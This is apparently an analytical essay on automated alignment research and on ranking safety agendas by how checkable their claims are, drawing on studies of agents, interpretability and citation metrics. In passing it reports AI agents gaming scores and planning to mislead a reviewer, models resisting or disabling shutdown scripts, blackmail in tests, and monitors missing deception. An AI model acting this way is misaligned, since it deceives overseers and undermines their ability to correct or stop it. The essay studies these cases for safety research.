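Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source. This safeguard also failed on mathematics and code, where methods that exploited quirks of the data still passed. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should try agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

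### From a weak model to a human supervisor

PGR matters for safety only if a weak model supervising a stronger one is similar enough to people supervising a superhuman system. The agents' score is not evidence that the two are similar, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

A small model's mistakes may differ from people's. It may misjudge a reply because it can't follow the text, whereas experts may all make the same mistake because they share a false assumption. A strong model trained on human writing might also learn and repeat human mistakes more easily than a small model's.

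The student probably also had much of the ability it needed before training began, so the teacher's labels mainly had to elicit that ability. A superhuman system might have no comparable ability to judge whether an argument about its own safety is sound.

Some methods also depend on the form of the task. One that scored 0.93 rewarded the student for confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two replies changed places. This check suits a choice between two options, but many judgements in alignment research don't take that form.

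Finally, computing PGR requires the right answers, which nobody would have for the questions that matter most about a superhuman system. Researchers can still test part of the resemblance. Bowkis and colleagues recommend studying tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for anyone else. On such tasks, non-experts could replace the weak model as teachers, and experts could supply the right answers. This would show whether the methods cope with human mistakes, but only those that other people can recognise.

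### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later tested agents on a wider range of problems. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, training small models of two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes per attempt.

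For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven and zero when a method makes no progress on one benchmark. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 57 per cent.

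According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the result, the selected methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

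These results depended on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third. Three teams that each used a single benchmark for jailbreaks also made progress that hardly carried over to other benchmarks.

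Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores were not always worth pursuing. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and tested four from each ranking on Petri, which scores behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
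| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the middle of the ranking to the top brought little or no further improvement. Four methods per failure are too few to show a general pattern, and Chen and colleagues present it as an open question.

The finding that the methods preserved the models' other abilities is also weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following showed a statistically clear decline. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check therefore ruled out a collapse in these abilities, which is much easier than showing that the methods did no harm.

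A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 produced a winning method. In most of them, the agent reran the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they meant to mislead the reviewer, so the monitor might miss cheating by an agent that left such plans out of its reasoning.

#### The comparison with human researchers

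Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The best human proposal for deception described its settings as starting values to tune. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which is not surprising because the people had never run their methods.

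The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

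In a fairer test of whether the agents needed human ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so current agents may need little help finding a training method once someone has chosen the failure to target and built the benchmarks. People still did that earlier work, including inspecting examples and model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark.

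The agents have also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full training closed 72 per cent in the released version. However, Petri scores also guided the agents' search, so this result lacks the independent check that the results on smaller models had.

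### When the answer key is another paper

Interpretability has no comparable set of benchmarks, so researchers sometimes test an agent by checking whether it can reproduce a published explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six circuits from earlier papers. The agent designed experiments to find what each component did, and a second model, GPT-5, compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust that result.

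Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160m as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Scoring the agent on matching conclusions also doesn't measure how well it does research. A simpler system that couldn't test its ideas did about as well as the agent, writing its explanation in one attempt from a fixed set of experimental results.

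The most serious problem was that Claude could already give one of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. It did not mention this knowledge during the research, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original paper, so nothing in its work revealed the problem. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

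Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could be due to memory or to a real pattern still visible despite the shuffling.

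They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The experts' groupings scored well above random ones on this test, and the agent's average fell between the two. But the test assesses only which heads belong together, so a grouping could score perfectly even if its description of each group's job was wrong.

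### Open-ended research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, to avoid the problem of memorised answers. Members of the original research teams graded the results as they would a conference submission. The test was of AI research in general, not alignment in particular. One question, about the personas that language models adopt, came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and is close to safety work. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

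Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

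The agents mostly failed on matters of judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful ones existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

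More feedback did not solve the problem. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, perhaps because there was no score to game.

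Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the submissions and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both this study and Chen and colleagues'. It did well when it could make about 150 attempts and get a reliable score for each, and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The studies also differed in their subjects, software and number of agents, so the contrast doesn't prove that the scoring caused the difference in results. But it does show that a model's success on measurable problems is a poor guide to how it will do on open-ended ones.

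### Will effort drift towards what can be measured?

If agents are good mainly at measurable work, research groups may do more and more of it and neglect the rest. One reason is cost. Chen and colleagues' agents ran for about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Measurable work also produces visible progress, which is easier to defend to a funder than a year spent on a vague question.

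Such a drift could be hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues list dividing resources between research directions as one of the tasks that people find hard to supervise. They also expect agents to eventually design their own metrics, and a flaw in one metric would spread to all the research that optimised it. Chen and colleagues add that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so progress on them would be slow even if someone could measure it.

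Wen and colleagues see the same division of labour as an advantage because it frees people from well-specified problems to work on vaguer ones. The vaguer problems benefit if they get more human attention, even if their share of all research falls. Suppose six people in a group of ten do measurable work and four work on the vaguer problems. If agents take over the measurable work and all six switch, the number of people on the vaguer problems rises from four to ten, even if agents now produce 95 per cent of the group's results. If the six instead build benchmarks and check the agents for cheating, the vaguer problems still have only four people. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck, so at least some of the saved time will probably go to that.

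Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that measurable progress could improve the checks themselves. Better weak-to-strong methods might let people train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. This would directly help with the claims that are hardest to check, but the methods would have to transfer much further than they have so far. The best one scored half as high on code as on mathematics, and the one tried in production made no detectable difference.

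Researchers could test the argument on finished research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training cutoff, a kind of test case that Bowkis and colleagues recommend. They could use the best weak-to-strong method to train one group of agents to judge such projects from their early stages, and train a second group directly on the same imperfect labels. If the first group's judgements matched the eventual results no better than the second group's, a higher PGR would not have made the later checks more reliable.

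## Do differences within agendas undermine rankings of agendas?

Few people have published rankings of alignment agendas. The closest to a ranking by checkability is *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. Its author was choosing a research area and wanted to know which ones AI systems would take over first. The post gives each of ten fields two scores out of five, one for how easily people can verify the field's outputs and one for how much AI companies stand to gain from automating it.

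| Field, in the order the author expects automation | Ease of verification | Economic incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (debate and other aids to human supervision) | 3 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| AI control (precautions against models that work against their developers) | 3 | 4 |
| Model organisms | 4 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
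| Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
| Field-building (starting organisations and communities) | 1 | 2 |
| Theoretical alignment (for example, which values an AI should have) | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised reasoners) | 1 | 1 |

The author calls these scores rough and hand-wavy, so they are weak evidence about the fields themselves. They are more useful as an illustration, because the author explains each one. Interpretability gets 5 because researchers can check steering and probes against a model's outputs, though the author expects new methods to be harder to check. Evaluations get 2 because they are difficult to design, though the author thinks tests of capability are easier to validate than tests of alignment. Technical governance goes up to 3 because a few parts, such as hardware tracking, give clear feedback. The author seems to have scored interpretability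 by its easiest work and evaluations by their hardest.

The highest and lowest scores, 5 and 1, can't be averages over varied claims, because a field would average either score only if every claim in it got that score. But interpretability includes the barely testable claim that a feature dictionary is complete, and agent foundations includes the proof about logical induction. Both fields might have got 5 if the author had scored them by their easiest claims to check, or 1 if by their hardest. The four-point gap may therefore depend largely on which work the author had in mind.

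### A survey of smaller areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked much smaller areas. It divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas, and 53 of the 515 researchers invited scored the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. A sub-area was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Tractability in this sense overlaps with checkability, though they aren't the same, because people can only measure an advance if they have some way to check it.

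O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 sub-areas with enough ratings. The table shows five sub-areas clearly about interpretability and two theoretical ones. Embedded agency is the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

| Sub-area | Tractability | People rating it | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.00 | 7 | 13 |
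| Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 3.80 | 5 | 27 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.29 | 7 | 50 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.20 | 10 | 53 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.43 | 7 | 55 |
| Embedded agency | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.17 | 6 | 60 |

Feature and circuit analysis scored level with the two theoretical areas, which are close to what the LessWrong author calls agent foundations. Validating interpretability methods scored almost a full point higher. A single score for interpretability would have hidden the gap between these two kinds of interpretability work.

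However, the samples are very small, and feature and circuit analysis was among the sub-areas the experts disagreed about most. If we treat the ratings as independent, the gap of 0.83 between the highest and lowest interpretability scores is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Sorting research by how people evaluate it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doesn't rank agendas. He sorts research by the means people have of evaluating it:

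1. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a quantitative measure improved. Work on weak-to-strong training is an example when the aim is a higher score.
2. In "normal science", they use experiments, predictions and formal methods such as mathematical proof.
3. In "conceptual research", they have neither experiments nor proofs to rely on, so they have to think and argue about it.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about evaluating the first kind of research and least optimistic about the third. He bases this on the historical record, in which physicists and biologists have made a lot of clear progress and often agree about it, while disagreements about philosophy and the future tend to persist. He calls this picture highly simplified.

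His examples place work from the same agenda in different categories. He counts Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate as conceptual, but experiments on whether debate leads an uninformed judge to the right answer as empirical. The classification can also change over time, because he counts research as conceptual only if people can't test it when they need to evaluate it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions.

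Carlsmith's groups are probably more uniform than agendas, since he defines them by something that directly affects checkability. But checkability still varies within them. He lists *Logical Induction* as conceptual, which fits the claim that it will help with alignment, but the paper also proves its central theorem, and he counts mathematics as normal science. Normal science also includes both the adding network and the disputed circuits in GPT-2.

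### The argument, premise by premise

The case against giving each agenda one score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ranking gives each agenda a single score for checkability.
2. The claims within an agenda vary widely in checkability.
3. This variation is larger than the differences between the agendas' scores.
4. Therefore, knowing an agenda's score tells us little about how checkable any particular claim is.

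The first premise is true of the LessWrong ranking but not of the survey, which scored several parts of interpretability separately. The second premise has good support, since each agenda examined so far contains some claims that people can check almost completely and others that they can barely check at all. In debate, the theorems are of the first kind, and the assumption that human judges make only small systematic errors is of the second.

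The third premise is the weakest, because nobody has tested it. Testing it would require scoring the checkability of a representative sample of claims from several agendas on the same scale, then comparing the spread within agendas with the differences between agendas. Each claim would need several raters, because otherwise a rater's mistakes would look like real variation within an agenda and make the agenda's score seem less informative than it is.

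The conclusion also applies only to particular claims. A score can be a poor guide to individual claims and still accurately reflect an agenda's average checkability.

### A worked example

Suppose that two invented agendas have five claims each, scored from 1 (barely checkable) to 5 (almost completely checkable).

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 |
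| Mean | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Highest | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 |

A ranks first by mean, median or highest score, but B ranks first by lowest score. All four measures accurately summarize the same ten scores.

Picking one claim at random from each agenda gives 25 possible pairs. A's two claims with a score of 5 score higher than all five of B's, which accounts for 10 pairs. A's claim with a score of 4 scores higher than three of B's and ties with two. Its claim with a score of 2 ties with one and scores lower than four, and its claim with a score of 1 scores lower than all five. The higher-ranked agenda, A, therefore supplies the more checkable claim in 13 pairs, only slightly more than half. The two claims are equally checkable in 3 pairs, and B's is more checkable in 9.

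Agenda membership explains about 0.6 per cent of the variance in the claims' scores. The mean of all ten scores is 3.3, and their squared distances from it add up to 16.1. If every claim had its own agenda's mean score, the total would be only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which is about 0.6 per cent of 16.1. Guessing 3.3 for every claim gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.269 points. Guessing the mean of each claim's agenda instead lowers the error to 1.265.

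Means and variances assume equal steps on the scale, which is doubtful because the step from "barely checkable" to the next level may matter more than the others. If that step were twice as large, A's lowest claim would count as 0 and the two means would be equal at 3.2. If it were larger still, B's would be higher. The count of pairs doesn't depend on this assumption, since it uses only the order of the scores.

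### When one agenda is ahead at every level

We deliberately chose close scores for A and B. Suppose instead that agenda C scores 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, one point more than B at each position. C has a higher mean, median, maximum and minimum than B, so we can rank it above B without deciding which summary to use. If we compare every claim from C with every claim from B, C's claim scores higher in 17 of the 25 pairs, ties in 6 and scores lower in 2.

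Agenda membership still explains only 31 per cent of the variance between C and B, so most of the variation is within agendas. Large differences within agendas therefore do not undermine a ranking unless the ranking also depends on which summary we choose.

Clear cases like C are hard to find among the agendas examined so far. Each has some claims that score near 5 and others near 1, so none can be far ahead at both ends. Agendas could still differ greatly in how many claims they have near the top, middle and bottom of the scale, but nobody has counted them. Field-building, which the LessWrong author scored low, is a more plausible candidate, because it is hard to tell whether a new organisation has made any difference, and finding out may take years.

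### Are the examples picked from the extremes?

A defender of rankings could object that the contrasts in this debate are between the most and least checkable claims in each agenda. One example contrasts a network that does addition with a complete list of features, but most research is about neither. A large agenda will also tend to have more extreme examples than a small one just because it contains more claims.

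Suppose an agenda has 100 claims, of which 98 score 3, one scores 5 and one scores 1. The scores span the whole scale, but their standard deviation is only 0.28, and an overall score of 3 is exactly right for 98 of the claims. Citing only the claims that score 1 and 5 would exaggerate how much the agenda varies.

The objection is fair, and it makes the range from the easiest claim to the hardest a poor measure of variation. There is some evidence that ordinary claims vary too. Joshi and colleagues coded published interpretability claims that nobody chose for being extreme, and these differed widely in how far their wording went beyond their evidence. But the study covered only one agenda, and the match between wording and evidence is only one part of checkability, so it can't show whether the differences within interpretability are larger than those between interpretability and debate.

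### Is the score meant to describe typical work?

A score can be useful without fitting every claim. The LessWrong author wanted to predict which fields AI systems would automate first, and what most researchers in a field do is relevant to that. A funder who supports many projects has a similar reason to care about averages. If we draw 100 claims at random from A and 100 from B, allowing repeats, A's sample has the higher average about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when we draw one claim from each. The small difference between the agendas becomes useful in the larger samples because the variation between claims largely averages out.

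Ranking agendas by their average checkability works only if the decision depends on the average. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are also the most important. A developer who wants to know whether a system is safe can't make up for an untestable assumption with many well-tested results about something else.

An average can also rise without any improvement in the hard cases. Suppose AI agents add 15 claims to agenda A, all with a score of 5. Its mean rises from 3.4 to 4.6, but the claims that scored 2 and 1 are as hard to check as before. Agendas may come to look more checkable in this way, since agents are most productive where a computer can score their work.

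### Can better boundaries solve the problem?

The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of choice. The *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes its grouping as subjective. The LessWrong author considered treating emergent misalignment as part of model organisms but separated them, and gave one a 3 and the other a 4.

Redrawing the boundaries between agendas can greatly change how much of the variance they explain. If we split agenda A into one group with scores of 5, 5 and 4 and another with scores of 2 and 1, the group means are about 4.7 and 1.5. The claims are the same, but the three groups (these two and B) now explain about 75 per cent of the variance, up from 0.6 per cent.

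This answers the argument, but it gives up much of what the original ranking offered. A's two groups may belong to the same case for safety, with the easy claims supporting a method and the hard ones being that it will work where it is needed. A funder who supports only the first group would get reliable results but might never learn whether the method makes any system safer. This leaves the problem of how to treat claims that an agenda needs, which is the reason for ranking agendas by their hardest necessary claim.

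How people choose the boundaries also matters. Grouping claims by their scores guarantees that the groups will explain most of the variance. The result is meaningful only if the groups are based on something else, such as the kind of evidence available, and then predict the scores of new claims. Carlsmith's categories could in principle pass this test. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) instead divides research by type of work, separating technical execution from formalising problems and choosing directions.

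### A precedent: journal impact factors

Scientists have argued for decades about a similar use of group scores. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations that year to articles it published in the previous two years. Universities and funders have often used this journal-wide average to judge individual papers and the people who wrote them.

In *Citation Statistics*, a report for three international mathematical organisations, Adler, Ewing and Taylor (2009) compared papers from journals of the American Mathematical Society. Papers in its *Transactions* had an average of 0.846 citations, about twice the 0.434 for its *Proceedings*. But a randomly chosen *Proceedings* paper had at least as many citations as a randomly chosen *Transactions* paper 62 per cent of the time. It had at least as many as a random paper from the society's leading journal 32 per cent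 of the time, although that journal's average was about six times higher. This happens because most papers receive few citations and a few highly cited ones raise the average.

The 62 per cent figure counts ties against the higher-ranked journal, and ties are common when so many papers have no citations. *Citation success index* (2016) reports a more favourable result for journals with more citations. If one journal's impact factor is 10 and another's is 5, a paper from the first has about a 70 per cent chance of having more citations than a paper from the second. *Evaluating research and researchers by the journal impact factor* (Brito and Rodríguez-Navarro, 2018) found that comparing papers by journal rarely fails when the impact factors differ tenfold, but can otherwise be little better than tossing a coin. The group score is therefore informative about individual papers when the gap between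 groups is large, as it is between agendas C and B, but nearly useless when the gap is small.

Evidence in favour of group scores can also be easy to misread. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review, cites a study of 46,849 articles by Norwegian scientists. About 91 per cent of the highly cited articles had appeared in journals with an above-average impact factor for their field. This doesn't mean that most papers in such journals are highly cited. Suppose that, of 2,000 papers, half are in above-average journals and 100 are highly cited. If 91 of those 100 are in the above-average journals, the other 909 papers in those journals are not highly cited. Similarly, most of the easily checked claims in alignment could come from one agenda even if most of that agenda's claims were hard to check.

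A group's reputation can also affect how people treat its members. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) compares papers that were each published in two different journals. The copies in the journals with higher impact factors averaged 11.9 citations, and the other copies averaged 6.33. The papers were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference, although the higher-ranked journals may have had more readers. If reviewers came to think of interpretability as a field that scores 5 out of 5, they might check its weaker claims less carefully, though nobody appears to have tested this.

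#### When the group score is the better guide

Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, argue that uneven citation counts don't by themselves rule out using impact factors to assess single papers, although many critics have concluded that they do. People usually want to know a paper's value, and a journal's average citation count might be a better sign of that than the paper's own citations, which are an imperfect one.

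Waltman and Traag illustrate this with 200 papers, half of high value and half of low value, published in two journals. Journal 1 has 80 of the valuable papers and journal 2 has 20. If citations classify 90 per cent of papers correctly, choosing the 100 most cited papers finds 90 valuable ones, while choosing everything in journal 1 finds 80. If citations classify only 70 per cent correctly, choosing by citations finds 70, and choosing by journal still finds 80. Their computer simulations confirm that the impact factor can be the more accurate guide.

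The same reasoning applies to agendas. Suppose people score the checkability of individual claims with some random error. For A and B, the agenda's mean is a better guide to a claim's checkability than the claim's own score only if that error is typically larger than about 1.26 points on the five-point scale. For C and B, whose claims vary less within each agenda, the threshold is about 0.75 points. An agenda's score can therefore be useful when its claims are similar and people are bad at judging them one at a time.

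Real agendas may not often meet these conditions. Journal editors select papers partly for quality, which makes the papers in a journal more alike, but nobody selects the claims in an agenda for being equally checkable. People can also often tell quickly whether a claim has ground truth or covers only a few cases. Several raters may make the same mistakes, but averaging their scores over a whole agenda would not remove those mistakes either.

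## Ranking agendas by the hardest-to-check claim they depend on

Averaging checkability across an agenda's claims gives every claim the same weight, even those the agenda could do without. One alternative is to rank each agenda by the hardest-to-check claim that its case for safety depends on. This requires a way to tell which claims the case depends on.

### The removal test

An agenda depends on a claim if its argument that a system is safe fails without that claim. To find such claims, a reader can write out the argument, delete one claim at a time and check whether the rest still supports the conclusion.

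Interpretability researchers might argue that a model has no hidden goal, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from its developers. Their evidence might be that they trained a feature dictionary on the model, read the descriptions of its entries and found no such goal.

| Claim | What happens if someone deletes it |
|---|---|
| Any goal the model has would appear as a feature in the layers that researchers examined | The argument fails, because the goal might take another form or lie in another layer |
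| The dictionary contains every feature in those layers | The argument fails, because the goal might be one of the missing features |
| The descriptions are accurate enough for a reader to recognise a goal | The argument fails, because the goal might have a misleading description |
| No description in the dictionary matches a hidden goal | The argument fails, because the search might have found one |
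| The model will not acquire a hidden goal later | The argument still covers the model as it was, but not its future use |
| Changing some entries changes what the model writes | The argument still stands |
| The same research group has explained how a toy network adds | The argument still stands |

The last two claims may be evidence for a premise of the argument, even though neither is a premise itself. Success with a toy network is a small reason to trust the group's descriptions of features in a larger model. If it were the only reason, deleting it would leave no support for the claim that those descriptions are accurate. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to list the premises and trace the evidence for each.

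The test can also make a claim look more demanding than it needs to be. The argument requires only that the dictionary include every feature related to a goal, so a missing feature for commas would do no harm. But this narrower claim is hardly easier to check, because nobody knows beforehand what form a hidden goal would take.

The removal test evaluates only the argument. If the dictionary turns out to be incomplete, researchers lose this particular reason for believing that the model has no hidden goal, but the model may still have none.

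### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The argument about hidden goals depends on coverage, but many other uses of interpretability don't need it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and looks for a "proxy task", a related task on today's models that shows whether a method works. It uses whatever method works best, including simply reading a model's written reasoning.

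One of the team's main examples is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a direction in activation space from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to make the model less aware of the test. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

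The conclusion that the perfect score was misleading depends on the claim that the subtraction made the model less aware of the test and did not itself push the model towards bad behaviour. It doesn't depend on a complete list of features. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the subtraction itself caused the bad behaviour, but doesn't think this explains the result. This possibility is worth checking because several other directions stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it blackmail anyone, which was one of the behaviours the test looked for. Researchers could, for example, see whether random directions of the same strength also increase misbehaviour.

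In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes another use, finding out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. Google DeepMind calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", because researchers need enough evidence about one incident and don't have to show that the model never schemes.

The team had tried this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is good evidence about this model in this situation, but a poor basis for a general claim, because the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted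 shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends interpretability's original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that this understanding would help to distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He also expects it to last longer, because people who know why a method works can better predict which changes to a model would break it. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

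Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that want to make systems safer soon, and the ambitious approach to teams whose main goal is to guarantee in the long run that harmful behaviour is absent. The two approaches share many tools, but they differ in the hardest-to-check claim they depend on.

| What people want to conclude | Hardest claim it depends on | Does it need full coverage? |
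|---|---|---|
| A model did well on a test because it recognised the test | Making the model less aware of the test had no side effect that explains the change | No |
| A model did something harmful because it was confused | No other explanation fits the evidence about this incident equally well | No |
| A new method will help with future models | Success on the proxy task predicts success on the real one | No |
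| A model has no hidden goal | The search missed no feature related to a goal | Yes, at least for such features |

The pragmatic approach therefore replaces the claim about coverage with other claims, and the claim about proxy tasks can be very hard to check. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector might get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every case of strategic deception. Google DeepMind has similar doubts about the contest in which Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a planted objective. The teams could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and such documents might not exist for a model that had developed a hidden goal on its own.

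Gao's approach can also be useful even if it only partly succeeds. He thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to interpret GPT-2. But he says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A commenter on his post doubts that anyone could perfectly answer even a single question about a model, since that would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

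Interpretability has no single hardest-to-check claim, because people use it to argue for conclusions that depend on different claims. Anyone ranking agendas by their hardest-to-check claim therefore has to specify the conclusion.

### The weakest-claim rule

After fixing an agenda's conclusion and identifying the claims it depends on, people can apply the weakest-claim rule, under which the agenda is only as checkable as the least checkable of those claims. Hypothetical agenda A has a higher average score than agenda B, but B ranks above A under this rule if each agenda's conclusion depends on its lowest-scoring claim.

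The best justification comes from probability. If an argument needs both claim X and claim Y, it works only when both are true, and this can't be more probable than X alone or Y alone. The same holds for any number of claims:

*P*(all the claims are true) ≤ the lowest *P* of any single claim

If an argument needs three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4, the probability that all three are true is at most 0.4, even if the 0.95 claim becomes certain. Similarly, if a safety case needs human judges' systematic errors to be small, more proofs about debate would not make up for uncertainty about those errors.

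Adding easily checked results to an agenda would raise its average checkability, but it doesn't improve the agenda's rank under this rule unless the results help people check the hardest claim. Funders can also use the rule to identify which claim needs work. These are advantages, but the rule gives the wrong answer in several kinds of case.

### Many likely claims or one doubtful one

The probability of an argument's least probable claim is only an upper limit on the probability of the whole argument. Suppose one argument needs four independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, and another needs a single claim with a probability of 0.7. Ranking them by their least probable claims puts the first argument ahead, but its probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so it is less likely to hold than the second.

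If the argument needed three independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 73 per cent, and the ranking would be right. The more claims an argument needs, the less you can tell about the whole from its weakest claim. With twenty such claims, the chance that all are true is only about 12 per cent.

The result also depends on how people divide the argument. Someone could split a claim with a probability of 0.66 into four narrower claims at 0.9 each. The lowest probability would rise from 0.66 to 0.9, although the argument had not changed. An agenda whose researchers spell out every assumption could therefore outrank one whose researchers make the same assumptions in a single sentence.

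People who have reasonable estimates of the probabilities should combine them instead of looking only at the lowest. This requires knowing how the claims are related. If the four claims are true or false together, the probability that all are true is 0.9. If no two of them can fail at the same time, their failure probabilities add up to 0.4 and the probability that all are true is 0.6. If they are independent, it is 0.66, near the bottom of this range. Because the range includes 0.7, the four-claim argument could be better or worse than the one at 0.7.

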